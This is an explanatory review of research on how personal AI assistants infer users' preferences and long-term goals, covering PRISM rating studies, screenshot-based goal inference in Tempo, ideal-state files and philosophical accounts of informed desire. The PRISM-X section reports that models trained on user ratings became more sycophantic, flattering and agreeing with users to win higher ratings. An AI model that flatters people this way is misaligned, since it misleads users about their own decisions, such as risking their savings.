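The largest comparison used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people from many countries said what they wanted from AI systems and then rated the systems' answers. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of seven qualities, including safety, creativity and helpfulness. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 answer ratings from 1,396 participants to find out whether people gave higher ratings to answers with the qualities they had called important.

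To find out, they first had to decide which answers were safe, creative or helpful. They tried three methods.

| Measure | How it works | Average link with stated priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | A program counts something meant to represent the quality, such as cautionary phrases for safety | 0.00 |
| Lens composite | A formula combines 12 features of the text, according to how well they predict the qualities people said they saw in answers | 0.33 |
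| Aggregate profile | Other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the answer, averaged for each quality | 0.85 |

The last column comes from a model in which the number of rating points a quality earns depends on the person:

points for quality *k* = *β*ₖ + *γ*ₖ*S*ₖ

Here *S*ₖ is how important the person said quality *k* was compared with the other six, and *β*ₖ is how much someone who gave the quality middling importance rewards it. If people reward what they say matters, *γ*ₖ should be above zero. The table gives the average *γ* for the seven qualities.

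When the researchers used other people's impressions as the measure, participants tended to reward the qualities they had called important. This link disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality, so participants weren't simply favouring models that were good at everything. The text proxies alone could make it look as if people don't know what they want, probably because the program was counting the wrong thing. The number of cautionary phrases in an answer had almost nothing to do with how safe people found it.

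A personal assistant could easily make the same mistake. Our user may say her family comes first but leave time with them, such as the walk home from school, out of her calendar. If the assistant checks her statement by counting the hours marked "family" there, it may decide that she doesn't mean it.

Even the strongest link was a difference of only 0.85 points, while one person's ratings of the answers to a single prompt typically spanned 52 points. Also, an aggregate profile describes a model in general, so it can't help an assistant choose between two answers from the same model.

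Concrete requests revealed more than rankings did about how long people wanted answers to be. Longer answers earned higher ratings, and length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature measured. The survey hadn't asked about length, but some participants mentioned it in their written feedback. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later conversations, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. People's rankings of the seven qualities had no detectable relationship to the weight they gave length. The program that searched the feedback found only about a fifth of the requests about length, and some of the comments it flagged weren't requests, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But an assistant will probably learn more about how long its answers should be from "keep it to three sentences" than from "I value helpful answers".

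### When personal information barely helps

Chen and colleagues then tested whether knowing about a person helps predict which answers they will prefer. They hid each conversation in turn and predicted how the participant would rank its answers. A pooled model, which treats everyone alike, ranked 65.8% of pairs of answers correctly. They then added different kinds of personal information.

| Addition to the pooled model | Change in percentage points |
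|---|---|
| Written feedback with concrete requests | +0.13 |
| Which AI models the person had rated highly | +0.13 |
| How much weight the person's ratings gave to length and other features | −0.02 |
| Stated priorities, used in four different ways | −0.23 to +0.02 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| A better pooled model with no personal information | +1.11 |

Neither statements nor past ratings helped much here. Ratings clearly beat stated priorities in only one of six direct comparisons, mainly because the way the priorities were used in that comparison made the predictions worse.

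People did differ in the weights they gave. Someone one standard deviation below the average gave length only about a quarter of the usual weight. But the median participant had six conversations, too few to identify who those people were. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02.

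The PRISM ratings are nearly three years old and concern 21 models that companies have since replaced. Those models were also told to keep answers under 50 words, so length may matter differently to someone whose assistant writes several pages. An assistant in daily use would soon have far more than six conversations to learn from.

### The same people two years later

In September 2025, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited the PRISM participants back, and 530 took part. Each held conversations on four topics with four AI models at once, without knowing which was which. All four models were versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

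| Model | What it had to go on | Share of first answers picked as best | Rating out of 100, compared with the basic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing extra | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted | A written description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Pooled | Training on everyone's 2023 ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Personal | The same training, plus ten learned codes that stood for the person | 31.8% | +5.8 |

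Training on ratings clearly helped, but most of the benefit came from the ratings of people in general. Adding the individual's own ratings raised the score by only about 1.5 points, which agrees with the reanalysis of the 2023 data.

The experiment didn't cleanly compare statements with choices, so the prompted model's poor result may not count against statements. Some of the written descriptions contained only demographic details such as age, gender and employment. Others were GPT-4o summaries that drew on the person's past ratings as well as their statements. The prompted model also wrote the shortest answers, which largely explains why people liked it less. When participants saw what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

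Kirk and colleagues also logged what participants did during the conversations, including which model they wrote to first after seeing the opening answers and how much they typed to each. These signals matched the model participants said they liked best only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick among the four. Participants typed no more to the pooled or prompted model than to the basic one, even though they rated the pooled model almost eight points above the prompted one. An assistant that learned only from usage logs would have missed this difference, which its users could easily report.

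Deliberate judgements were noisy too. Participants rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the two methods agreed on a favourite only 69% of the time. In a separate test, GPT-4o read the four conversations along with a description of each person's demographics, values and wishes for AI, and identified their favourite 40% of the time. The descriptions evidently contained some useful information, but much less than the person's own judgement of the conversations.

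Designers also have to consider which methods users will accept. On a 0-to-100 scale of acceptability, participants gave an average of 74 to methods that use what people deliberately provide, such as stated preferences and ratings. They gave an average of 53 to methods that infer preferences without asking, for example from demographics or chat history.

### What predicting a choice can't show

In the lottery and fiction experiments, an agent succeeded if it predicted another choice of the same kind. This measure favors past choices, because any habit or mistake that a person repeats improves the agent's score.

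Suppose our user wants to leave work at three on Tuesdays but always leaves at five because she can't say no to her manager. When the assistant asks what time she wants to leave, she says "about half past three".

| Evidence | Departure time it suggests | Error in predicting next Tuesday | Error about what she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices | 5:00 | None | 2 hours |
| Her statement | 3:30 | 1½ hours | ½ hour |

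More generally, let *b* be the gap between what a person does and what they want, and *s* the gap between what they say and what they want. If both gaps stay the same from week to week, past choices predict the next choice perfectly, however large *b* is, while the statement misses it by |*b* − *s*|. But the choices differ from the goal by |*b*| and the statement by |*s*|, so the statement is the better guide to the goal whenever |*s*| is smaller than |*b*|.

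How far this undermines the lottery result depends on the type of question. On the easy questions, hardly anyone would want an agent to pick the clearly worse lottery, so the agent given people's choices did serve them better. The benefit is less certain on the behavioural questions. The advantage of choices was greatest among people whose choices broke the standard rule, and it isn't clear whether those people were expressing a real taste for certainty or making an error they would like to correct. If it was an error, an agent that repeats it will serve them badly even though it scores well. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when statements and choices conflict, for example because someone gives in to temptation or wants to look good.

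Choices don't always guide an agent better than statements. In the fiction experiment, a survey worked better than five choices, and in the PRISM data, past ratings were hardly more useful than statements.

The *PRISM-X* experiment avoided this problem by asking people to judge what the models had written for them. But they gave their judgements within minutes, and people judging quickly can reward the wrong things. Training on ratings made the models more sycophantic, or more likely to flatter users and agree with them. Another AI model scored the trained versions half a point higher on a ten-point sycophancy scale, and each extra point was associated with about 2.3 more rating points from participants. Someone planning to put their savings into a friend's restaurant might give top marks to an assistant that praised the idea, then wish a year later that it had asked about the lease.

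### A test that could tell them apart

To find out which source better serves a person's goals, researchers would have to let each one guide real decisions and wait for the consequences. One possible design is:

1. Recruit people who say they want something that their records show they rarely do, such as leaving work early. If both sources recommend the same action, the test can't distinguish them.
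2. Ask each person to name in advance some results that would show the assistant had helped, such as the number of times they collected their child from school.
3. Have the assistant plan from the person's statements for one month and from their past choices for another, in random order and without revealing which is which.
4. After both months, ask the person which they were happier with, and let them choose one of the two arrangements for the next six months.

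People have to name the results beforehand because they may otherwise find reasons to approve of whatever happened, as participants in the photograph experiment did when they defended faces they hadn't chosen. But those named results are statements, and so is a report of being happier. A test that relied on them alone would favour statements, just as the lottery test favours choices. Asking people to choose between the two arrangements at the end helps to balance this, because they would have lived with both, although some might still choose on impulse.

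Disagreement between the measures could also be useful. Our user might collect her daughter far more often in the month when the assistant follows her statements, and say she was happier, but still choose the other arrangement because she is worried about her promotion. Her choice would reveal a goal missing from her statements, and the assistant could ask her about it.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each employee's answers became the instructions for their trading agent. Every employee had a budget of $100, and the company promised that they would actually exchange the goods their agents agreed on. To compare statements with choices, researchers could run the same market with a second set of agents that learned from people's past purchases, then ask everyone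 a month later which of their new things they were still glad to own.

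## Inferring long-term goals from computer use

An assistant could also look for goals that its user has never stated by observing what she does on her computer over days or weeks. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013) describes a 1990s system that estimated what people were trying to do in a program from their actions and queries. Microsoft based the Office Assistant in Office '97 on it. While that system inferred tasks within a program, Tempo, the research system that infers strivings from screenshots, tries to identify the long-term pursuits behind everything a person does on the computer.

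### From a screenshot to a striving

Tempo takes screenshots while someone uses a computer and sends them in small batches to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, which writes out what is on the screen. The model then builds a four-level hierarchy of operations, actions, activities and strivings. Sapkota and colleagues took the lower three levels from Activity Theory, which classifies behaviour by its purpose, and added Emmons's strivings as the top level.

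An operation is one thing that happened on the screen, such as browsing YouTube search results for classical music. It includes no claim about why the person did it.

An action is a run of operations with one immediate purpose. For example, someone messages a friend about a football game, searches for "Gareth Bale retirement" and reads about Bale on Wikipedia. Tempo groups these operations into one action (following up on the conversation), even though they took place in three applications. It starts a new action when the purpose seems to change, and it records which actions followed one another or overlapped.

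An activity is a recurring pattern of actions with a shared motive. Over several days, the paper's first author watched classical music performances, ordered food, looked into health-monitoring services and followed election news. Tempo combined these into an activity labelled "Managing homesickness and cultural identity". To identify activities, the model first proposes groups of actions based on their subject and timing. It then compares each group with the existing activities. It can match the group to one of them, update an outdated label, merge duplicate activities, or add a new activity. An activity stays provisional until it recurs in several batches.

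At the top level, Tempo combined the homesickness activity and one about health monitoring for the family into a striving about "preserving cultural identity and family connections while mitigating the isolation of life abroad". The model drafts strivings from the activities and then runs 21 checks on them. It merges duplicates and splits strivings that are too broad. It removes any striving that someone could finish, because that counts as a project. The model must also describe what the person is doing, so it can't write that they "want to" do something.

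Some of these checks may encourage the model to read too much into ordinary behaviour. They require it to look past the task for an underlying pursuit and to connect every activity to a striving, but people sometimes order food just because they are hungry. *Value Faces* (2026) describes a system that infers people's values from their messages and can answer "No data" when a conversation contains no evidence about a value. In pilot tests without this option, models gave low ratings to values that people hadn't discussed. A similar option would let Tempo avoid assigning a deeper purpose to an activity.

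Privacy filters remove some screenshots before they can affect the hierarchy. A program on the user's computer deletes any that contain details such as credit card numbers or health record identifiers. A second check uses what Tempo has inferred about the user's habits to judge what they would be willing to share. It would block a bank login page, for instance, if Tempo had never observed the user sharing financial information. Users can also pause recording or exclude applications and websites. Tempo stores the screenshots and inferences on the user's computer, but Gemini processes them in Google's cloud. The researchers didn't measure what the filters removed, so it is unclear whether filtering also hid evidence of health or financial goals.

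### What users say before recording starts

Before Tempo starts recording, the user answers twelve questions. Five are about their circumstances: their main roles, a typical weekday, what takes up their time and energy, what causes them stress, and what has changed recently or is about to. Six ask what "matters most to you or concerns you most" in work, relationships, personal growth, health, finances and education. The last asks for anything else that would help explain their computer use.

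Sapkota and colleagues deliberately don't ask users to specify their goals, because they want Tempo to infer them from behaviour. The questions they do ask are meant to gather facts that rarely show up on a screen, such as having a relative to care for. But asking someone what matters most to them in their relationships comes close to asking for a goal. If our user answered that she wants to know what is going on in her daughter's life, Tempo could write a striving about her daughter with little help from screenshots.

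### Correcting an inferred goal

Users can open a striving to see the activities, actions and screenshots behind it, and can make four kinds of edit.

| Edit | When it is useful | Effect on later inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a striving or activity | The idea is right but the description is wrong | Tempo keeps the user's exact words |
| Reassign an activity | It supports a different striving | The activity stays where the user put it |
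| Remove a striving, activity or action | The evidence is wrong or unrepresentative | Tempo finds a new place for what was underneath, and the model has instructions not to recreate a rejected striving |
| Merge two strivings or two activities | They are really the same | The merged entry keeps the evidence from both, and the model sees a record of the merge |

Tempo once filed the first author's Slack notifications about ethics paperwork and paper coordination under an activity about engaging with the lab community. That activity supported a striving about professional visibility, but the author had only been doing administrative work. When the author removed the activity, Tempo moved the notifications to a research activity and merged two strivings.

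Tempo's code can block changes to entries that the user has edited, but rejected strivings are probably harder to keep out, because the model could bring back the same idea in different words.

Permanent edits can also become outdated. The researchers suggest that future systems ask users to revisit old strivings and point out when new behaviour no longer fits them.

### A week with 14 people

Sapkota and colleagues recruited 19 people for the week-long trial, and 14 finished with enough data. The median participant provided 1,498 usable screenshots, or only about three hours of active screen time at the researchers' conversion rate.

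Three versions of Tempo processed the same screenshots. The full version used the hierarchy and the self-description, another used only the hierarchy, and the simplest used neither and wrote strivings directly from recent observations. Participants then rated the strivings without knowing which version had written them.

| Average rating from −3 to +3 | Simplest version | Hierarchy only | Full version |
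|---|---|---|---|
| Each striving: describes what I do or try to do | 1.37 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Each striving: matters to me | 1.38 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| Whole set: captures what I am trying to achieve | 0.93 | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| Whole set: reflects what matters to me, not just what I do | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Whole set: surfaced goals or connections I hadn't thought about | −0.21 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Adding the self-description improved individual strivings. Participants rated 87% of the full version's strivings positively for alignment, meaning that the striving mattered to them, compared with 73% when Tempo had only the hierarchy. The average rating across all four qualities rose by just 0.10 points. After adjusting for the number of strivings and for differences between participants, the researchers' statistical model estimated the improvement at 0.29 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03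 to 0.57. The simplest version did almost as well as the full one on alignment, so the self-description may partly have made up for a drop in alignment when the researchers added the hierarchy.

The hierarchy improved the set as a whole by an estimated 0.72 points (interval 0.10 to 1.34). The full version produced an average of 4.9 strivings per person, compared with 6.6 from the simplest version, which were often about specific things the person had done. For one student, the simplest version gave "honing the tactile 'juice' and mechanical impact of his game". The full version's description was "asserting creative and technical agency through independent game development" to build a professional identity outside his course, which comes closer to explaining why he works on the game but is harder to check.

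The trial didn't test the self-description without the hierarchy, or without any screenshots. A language model might have written many of the same strivings from the twelve answers alone. Checking this would be easy and would show how much a week of recording adds to a short questionnaire.

Participants also edited strivings in two views. One showed each striving beside the raw screenshots behind it, and the other let participants work down through a hierarchy of activities and actions. With the hierarchy, they understood much better why Tempo had inferred a goal (2.14 against 0.00 on the same scale) and found its evidence more useful (2.50 against 0.79). Some of this difference may be due to the strivings themselves, because the screenshot view used the simplest version's strivings and the hierarchy view used the full version's. Two of the 14 participants preferred the screenshots, one because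 that view took fewer clicks.

Participants often saw that a striving was wrong but couldn't correct it. One explained, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and wanted Tempo to suggest a few alternatives. Everyone edited the strivings in a single session at the end of the week, so the trial didn't test whether corrections lead to better strivings later.

### Where the strivings went wrong

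The strivings over-represented work, probably because people did more of their work than of their personal lives on a computer. Participants described relationships and health as central to their goals, but Tempo had captured little about either. Our user's screenshots would show many client calls but nothing of her walk home with her daughter.

Tempo also merged unrelated activities that looked similar or happened around the same time. The instructions tell the model to treat timing as only weak evidence of a shared purpose, but this evidently didn't prevent the error. Sapkota and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum amount of evidence before Tempo shows a striving.

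The self-description also caused errors, because Tempo sometimes gave the onboarding answers so much weight that it wrote confident strivings with no support in the person's behaviour. The participant who denied "pivoting to a career as a software engineer" was objecting to one of these. Another said that their answers had led Tempo to read too much into mundane actions.

Some participants changed their behaviour because Tempo was recording it. One worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp. Their screenshots therefore partly showed how they wanted to appear, a problem people usually associate with interviews. The effect faded during the week for a few participants, and one forgot that Tempo was running.

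### Other systems that learn by observation

Tempo builds on a system from *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025). A general user model is a collection of separate statements about a person, inferred from screenshots, emails or other records, each with a confidence score. If the user receives a wedding invitation, the system might record with full confidence that a friend has invited them, and with a confidence of 0.4 that they need a suit. When new evidence arrives, the system looks up related statements and revises them. It doesn't organise the statements under long-term goals.

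Eighteen people each gave the system their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements, 76% of which they considered correct. Shaikh and colleagues evaluated the confidence scores with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct statement and 0 for a wrong one. The system scored 0.17, where lower is better, and the researchers describe it as well calibrated. But giving every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored 0.18, so the confidence scores did little to separate true statements from false ones overall. They were more useful at the top of the scale, where participants considered every statement that the system had given full confidence to be correct.

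Emails gave a distorted picture of some participants' lives. For example, the system focused too heavily on one person's finances, or on a hobby or a recent purchase. It also mistook a phishing email for evidence of a participant's interests. Participants flagged seven of 180 statements as violations of their privacy, even though the system had a privacy check much like Tempo's second filter.

Unlike the Tempo trial, this research also tested whether the inferences were useful. Five people spent five days with Gumbo, an assistant that used a general user model to offer help without being asked. They rated 25% of its suggestions at least 6 out of 7. About another 21% were promising but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. One participant was delighted by a plan for moving house that accounted for their budget, roommate and move-in date. Gumbo could make that plan without knowing why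 they were moving.

A newer assistant called Coco uses general user models to learn when a person wants help. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, tested it with ten people for a week. They scored it on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards welcome offers and penalises both unwanted offers and times when the user had to ask. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. No comparison group used a version that didn't learn, so some of the improvement may have come from people getting used to Coco. Still, Coco can learn from a user's reaction to each offer, whereas a system that infers life goals may have to wait months to find out whether it was right.

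Conversations are another source of evidence. For *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, then used the chats to predict each person's answers to a 57-question survey of values. The predictions matched moderately well, but they overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Participants also objected when the system gave too much weight to something they had mentioned in passing. A month of chat can therefore leave out important values, much as a week of screenshots leaves out things done away from the computer, such as a walk home from school.

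### Why more data may not settle the matter

An assistant can correct these errors by observing for longer only if the new evidence is more likely under one goal than under the other.

Take the person who is planning a move to an unfamiliar city. Call building a stable home *A* and leaving a community where they no longer belong *B*. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(*A* | evidence) / *P*(*B* | evidence) = *P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*) × *P*(evidence | *A*) / *P*(evidence | *B*)

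Suppose the assistant starts with probabilities of 0.6 for *A* and 0.4 for *B*, a ratio of 1.5. If both goals would lead the person to do all the same research, the last fraction is 1. After a thousand more screenshots of budgets and school websites, the ratio is still 1.5. This happens even if the person acts perfectly sensibly, so the problem is simpler than separating people's wants from their mistakes.

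Suppose that a bigger, affordable home comes up two streets away and the person doesn't go to see it. If not going is four times as likely under *B* as under *A*, the ratio falls to 0.375, and the probability of *A* drops from 60% to 27%. But a suitable home might not come up during the week of recording, or at all. The assistant could instead ask, "Would you still move if you found a bigger place nearby?" The person may also want both things, in which case a system that has to choose one goal will be partly wrong whatever the evidence.

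Repeated evidence can also make a system too confident about why a user did something. Shaikh and colleagues give an example in which the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing and later sends some to a colleague during a meeting. The system raises its confidence from 6 to 10 out of 10 and concludes that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user. Sending the recipes is good evidence that the user likes them, but the user may have been planning a treat for the office rather than getting distracted.

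Knowing a user's past reasons can help an assistant when a situation recurs. *IntPro* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a library of a user's earlier situations, each labelled with what the user intended, and consults it when a new request is ambiguous. This could help our user's assistant with her weekly meetings, but few people move to a new city often enough to build such a record. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for assistants that operate a phone, separates details that an agent can infer from a user's history from details it can learn only by asking. An agent will often have to ask for the reason behind a rare decision.

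### Acting on a striving

The Tempo trial doesn't show how well the system would work for most people. Thirteen of the 14 participants were students or postdoctoral researchers, and the other was a startup founder. The researchers recruited them by word of mouth and through internal channels at their own institution. All 14 used one computer for both work and personal life, and had agreed to a week of screen recording. Participants recognised many of the strivings as long-standing, but their recognition is weak evidence that an inference is right, and one week is too short to show whether a striving lasts.

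The trial's participants never received help based on their strivings, but the researchers built a prototype that makes suggestions and describe how it worked for the first author. Late one night, the first author was looking at a health and safety monitoring service for family. A version without the hierarchy suggested comparing products or bookmarking the page. Tempo linked the browsing to the striving about family, detected that it conflicted with a deadline, and suggested setting aside 30 minutes before the next assignment to finish evaluating the service and send the author's parents an update.

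The second suggestion is more thoughtful if Tempo is right about the striving. If Tempo is wrong, the author gets an unwanted task and perhaps some guilt about not calling home, whereas an unnecessary bookmark does no harm. Assistants also struggle to act on much simpler goals. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) is a set of 143 tasks with simulated users. Agents had to infer what a user was trying to do, choose when to step in and carry out the work across several apps. The best model succeeded 42% of the time.

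A useful next experiment would compare two versions of the same assistant, one with access to people's strivings and one without. Participants would receive suggestions from both and report some weeks later which ones they were glad they had followed and which they regretted following. The regrets are important to record because an assistant that is wrong about a striving could keep steering someone towards the same unwanted goal.

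## Describing an ideal state that an assistant can act on

An assistant can correctly identify what someone cares about and still be unable to determine what to do next. "Staying close to family while living abroad" may accurately describe what a person is striving for, but it doesn't show which of tomorrow's tasks would help or how much help is enough. Daniel Miessler, who created the open-source assistant PAI, addresses this gap by giving his assistant the single job of moving him from his current state to his ideal state. He describes this approach in *Inside Nathan's Second Brain*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

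The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had spent several months building his own assistants, including one that could search five years of his messages. But he found writing down an ideal state intimidating. He usually asked himself what he could make progress on that day. The closest he had come to describing an ideal state was a wish to spend less time on his computer and more time exercising and being outside.

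Labenz told Miessler that he hadn't achieved this yet, though in his introduction to the episode he said he was starting to. Both could be true, but he gave no figures, so an assistant couldn't tell how much progress he had made or whether it had helped.

### What Miessler's assistant reads

TELOS, the part of PAI that holds the user's goals, is a set of text files. *Personal AI Infrastructure*, a website for the project, says PAI reads them before it does anything else. The files describe the user's current state, including activity, finances and social life, and the user's ideal state, with headings for health, creativity, freedom, money, relationships and daily rhythms. Open Skill Index's *Personal_AI_Infrastructure Telos*, a copy of the project's documentation, also lists files for problems, predictions, past traumas and things the user was wrong about. A record of past errors could be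 especially useful because it shows an assistant where the user's judgement tends to fail.

In *Telos*, Miessler publishes part of his own file. His missions include helping people to identify and pursue their purpose in life. An assistant could use that entry to decide which of his projects matters most, but not to judge whether a year's work had gone well.

Miessler starts describing his ideal state with an ideal day, including what he would see when he woke up. He then describes an ideal month and year, and where he wants to be in ten years. He pays particular attention to anything he hesitates to write down, because it may reveal a difference between what he wants and what he tells himself he wants. His own ideal, which he admits is partly about ego, is to continue his present work and be rich enough to fly around giving money away.

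A description like this still needs conditions that someone can check. Miessler (2026) explains in *Nobody is Talking About Generalized Hill-Climbing (at Runtime)* how PAI writes them. It first works out what the user asked for, what they implied, what they don't want and how people usually fail at the task. It then writes statements of 8 to 12 words, each of which must be true or false of the finished result. A simple task gets four to eight of these criteria, and a large project can get more than 150. When the work is done, PAI checks every criterion and tries again if any fail.

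This method suits a task whose result the user can inspect. One of Miessler's criteria for a set of encounters in a role-playing game was "No turn-one lethality possible", and a player could check that in minutes. His example of losing 20 kg, with criteria for the nutrition plan, the exercise routine, tracking and sustainability, is harder to check. If those criteria describe only the plan, the plan could meet them all on the day the assistant delivers it, before the user has lost any weight. A criterion for the goal would have to mention the user's weight, perhaps a year later.

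Miessler reports no trial of this method, and he has a reason to be enthusiastic about it because his work includes helping people and companies describe their ideal states. The method also starts from the user's own written description, which may not be fully reliable.

### Whose ideal it is

If Labenz answered the ideal-day questions, he could describe what he wants now, what he would want if he thought it through, or what he will want once he has lived that way for a while. For example, he might want to run every morning now, prefer swimming once he learned what running would do to his knees, and eventually care most about the people he met at the pool.

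Many philosophers have argued that a person's good depends on what they would want if they were better informed. Rosati (1995) called a family of such views, including those of John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, "Ideal Advisor" accounts. In Railton's account, something is good for a person if a fully informed, clear-thinking version of them, considering their actual situation, would want them to want it.

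The informed self has to be an adviser because its own wants would be the wrong ones for the assistant to follow. A fully informed Labenz would already know tomorrow's weather, so he wouldn't want to look at a forecast, but he would still want the real Labenz to look at one before a long hike.

The account fits the way people question their own desires. *Ideal Decisions* (2005) quotes Railton's observation that people who wonder whether something they want is really good for them usually feel that they know too little about it, themselves or the world, or suspect that they aren't thinking well. They want to know more and think more clearly.

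Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare two very different lives, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside, and he may be able to learn this only by living them. If he lives them in sequence, the earlier lives will affect how he experiences the later ones. Someone who has just been a celebrated podcaster may experience a quiet life in the mountains as a loss, although a person who had never been famous would love it. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But he would then have to judge the lives from his standpoint at that moment, which could be quite different from the standpoints he had while living them. Informed versions of the same person at different ages might also give different advice.

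*Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument on the forum LessWrong, replies that the argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake. It cites a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who points out that people can't compare ice cream flavours with perfect precision either, but still choose between them. This reply is more useful to someone designing an assistant than to a philosopher defining a good life, because a definition has to hold in difficult cases too, whereas an assistant could say that it can't rank two lives and help with whichever one the user picks.

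Rosati has a different objection, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review of her article. Suppose a person without empathy freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand fully how this hurts them, but she may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie that an imaginary chocolate-loving self would enjoy. Rosati concludes that such advice might not connect with anything the person cares about.

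Rosati also doubts that the adviser makes sense, because someone who fully appreciated both a life of close attention to other people and a life of cheerful insensitivity would have to be so changeable that they had no personality left to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is very hard to imagine. He thinks she might accept a weaker account, in which a person needs to know everything they are capable of knowing. Rosati describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available. Murphy (1999) likewise suggests that a more modest requirement might avoid both her criticisms and Sobel's. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) argues that informed-preference theories are more plausible than their critics maintain.

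Rosati also argues that full-information accounts deal poorly with ideals that conflict with a person's current motivations. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them. For example, Labenz clearly enjoys building software but wishes to spend less time at his computer. If Beaulieu is right, an assistant shouldn't dismiss that wish as mere talk just because Labenz usually acts on the enjoyment instead.

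Future wants are no easier to use. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who knows they will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single, so their later preference will count against whichever they choose. If a person would instead come to be content with either life, their future wants give an assistant no reason to recommend one over the other. An assistant that can influence which life the person comes to be content with could also make its own recommendation self-fulfilling.

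### A description the user can revise

An assistant can't calculate what Labenz would want on full reflection. Neither of them knows how he would feel about a year with much less computing. To simulate his reflection, the assistant would have to separate his wants from his mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. Even if the assistant reached the right answer, Labenz might not recognise it as his own, and acting on it anyway would override him.

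An assistant can still help Labenz reflect a little. Rosati's ordinary conditions are a reasonable guide to when it should try. It can wait until the user isn't upset or rushed, give them one relevant fact and ask what they think. It might tell Labenz that making one fewer episode a month would save him ten hours at the computer, and ask whether he would make that trade. His answer would be better informed than his original wish, though he might still change his mind.

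The assistant could then record something like: "June. Wants less computer time, more exercise, more time outside. Would not cut episodes. Hasn't decided whether phone time counts. Ask again in September, or sooner if his work changes." This is enough to plan the next few weeks. It also records what he hasn't decided, so the assistant has less reason to treat a gap in the description as permission.

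### Ends, means and the park bench

Before choosing criteria, the assistant has to know which of Labenz's three wishes are ends (Keeney calls these fundamental objectives) and which are only means. Laddering is one way to find out. Miessler separates ends from means by writing down a way of life instead of a sum of money. He could become rich and never give money away, or give money away without being rich by working for someone else's foundation.

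Labenz hopes to spend less time at his computer by becoming able to do as much from his phone as from his desk. Whether this would bring him closer to his ideal state depends on why he wants to leave the desk. The phone would solve the problem if he is tired of sitting indoors, but not if he is tired of looking at screens.

The assistant could ask the user, "If you did all your work on your phone from a park bench, would that be a win?" Suppose he says it would be half a win, because he also wants to spend fewer hours working on any screen. The criterion should then cover the phone as well as the computer.

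He may also want less screen work only because it would leave more time for exercise and being outside. In that case, the assistant should track it as a step in the plan but not count it as a success. Otherwise, an evening spent watching television instead of working at the computer would look like progress. In the example below, he wants all three for their own sake.

### Setting levels and scoring them

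A yes-or-no criterion is too coarse for goals like these. If the target is three exercise sessions a week, going from none to two counts as a failure. Goal attainment scaling, which Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced in 1968 for mental health services, scores each goal on five levels from −2 to +2, where 0 is the expected result and higher scores are better. Clinicians now use it for patients whose goals differ widely, and the *Study protocol for The GOAL Trial* describes its use with frail older people with kidney disease.

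*Use of Goal Attainment Scaling to Measure Educational and Rehabilitation Improvements* recommends equally spaced levels that differ in only one way, such as frequency or duration. The assistant and the user should also agree on the levels before starting, so that neither can adjust them to fit the results. Labenz gave no numbers, so the ones below are invented.

| | Screen work, hours a week | Exercise sessions a week | Hours outside a week |
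|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 60 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 55 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 (expected) | 50 | 3 | 6 |
| +1 | 45 | 4 | 8 |
| +2 | 40 | 5 | 10 |
| *At the start* | 55 | 2 | 5 |
| *After three months* | 40 | 3 | 4 |

Labenz has cut his screen work dramatically (+2) and exercises as often as expected (0). But he now exercises in an indoor gym, and his time outside has fallen from five hours to four (−1).

Kiresuk and Sherman's formula combines the results into one score:

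*T* = 50 + 10 Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / √[(1 − *ρ*) Σ*w*ᵢ² + *ρ*(Σ*w*ᵢ)²]

Here *x*ᵢ is the result for goal *i*, *w*ᵢ is its weight, and *ρ* is how strongly the goals' results rise and fall together. Clinicians conventionally set *ρ* to 0.3. The square root keeps scores comparable between people with different numbers of goals. If each result has a standard deviation of 1 and every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, the expression under the root is the variance of the weighted sum. Dividing the sum by the root and multiplying by 10 therefore gives scores with a standard deviation of 10, around an average of 50.

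With three weights of 1, the results add up to 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. The expression under the root is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.8, and its square root is 2.19. The score is 50 + 10/2.19, or about 54.6.

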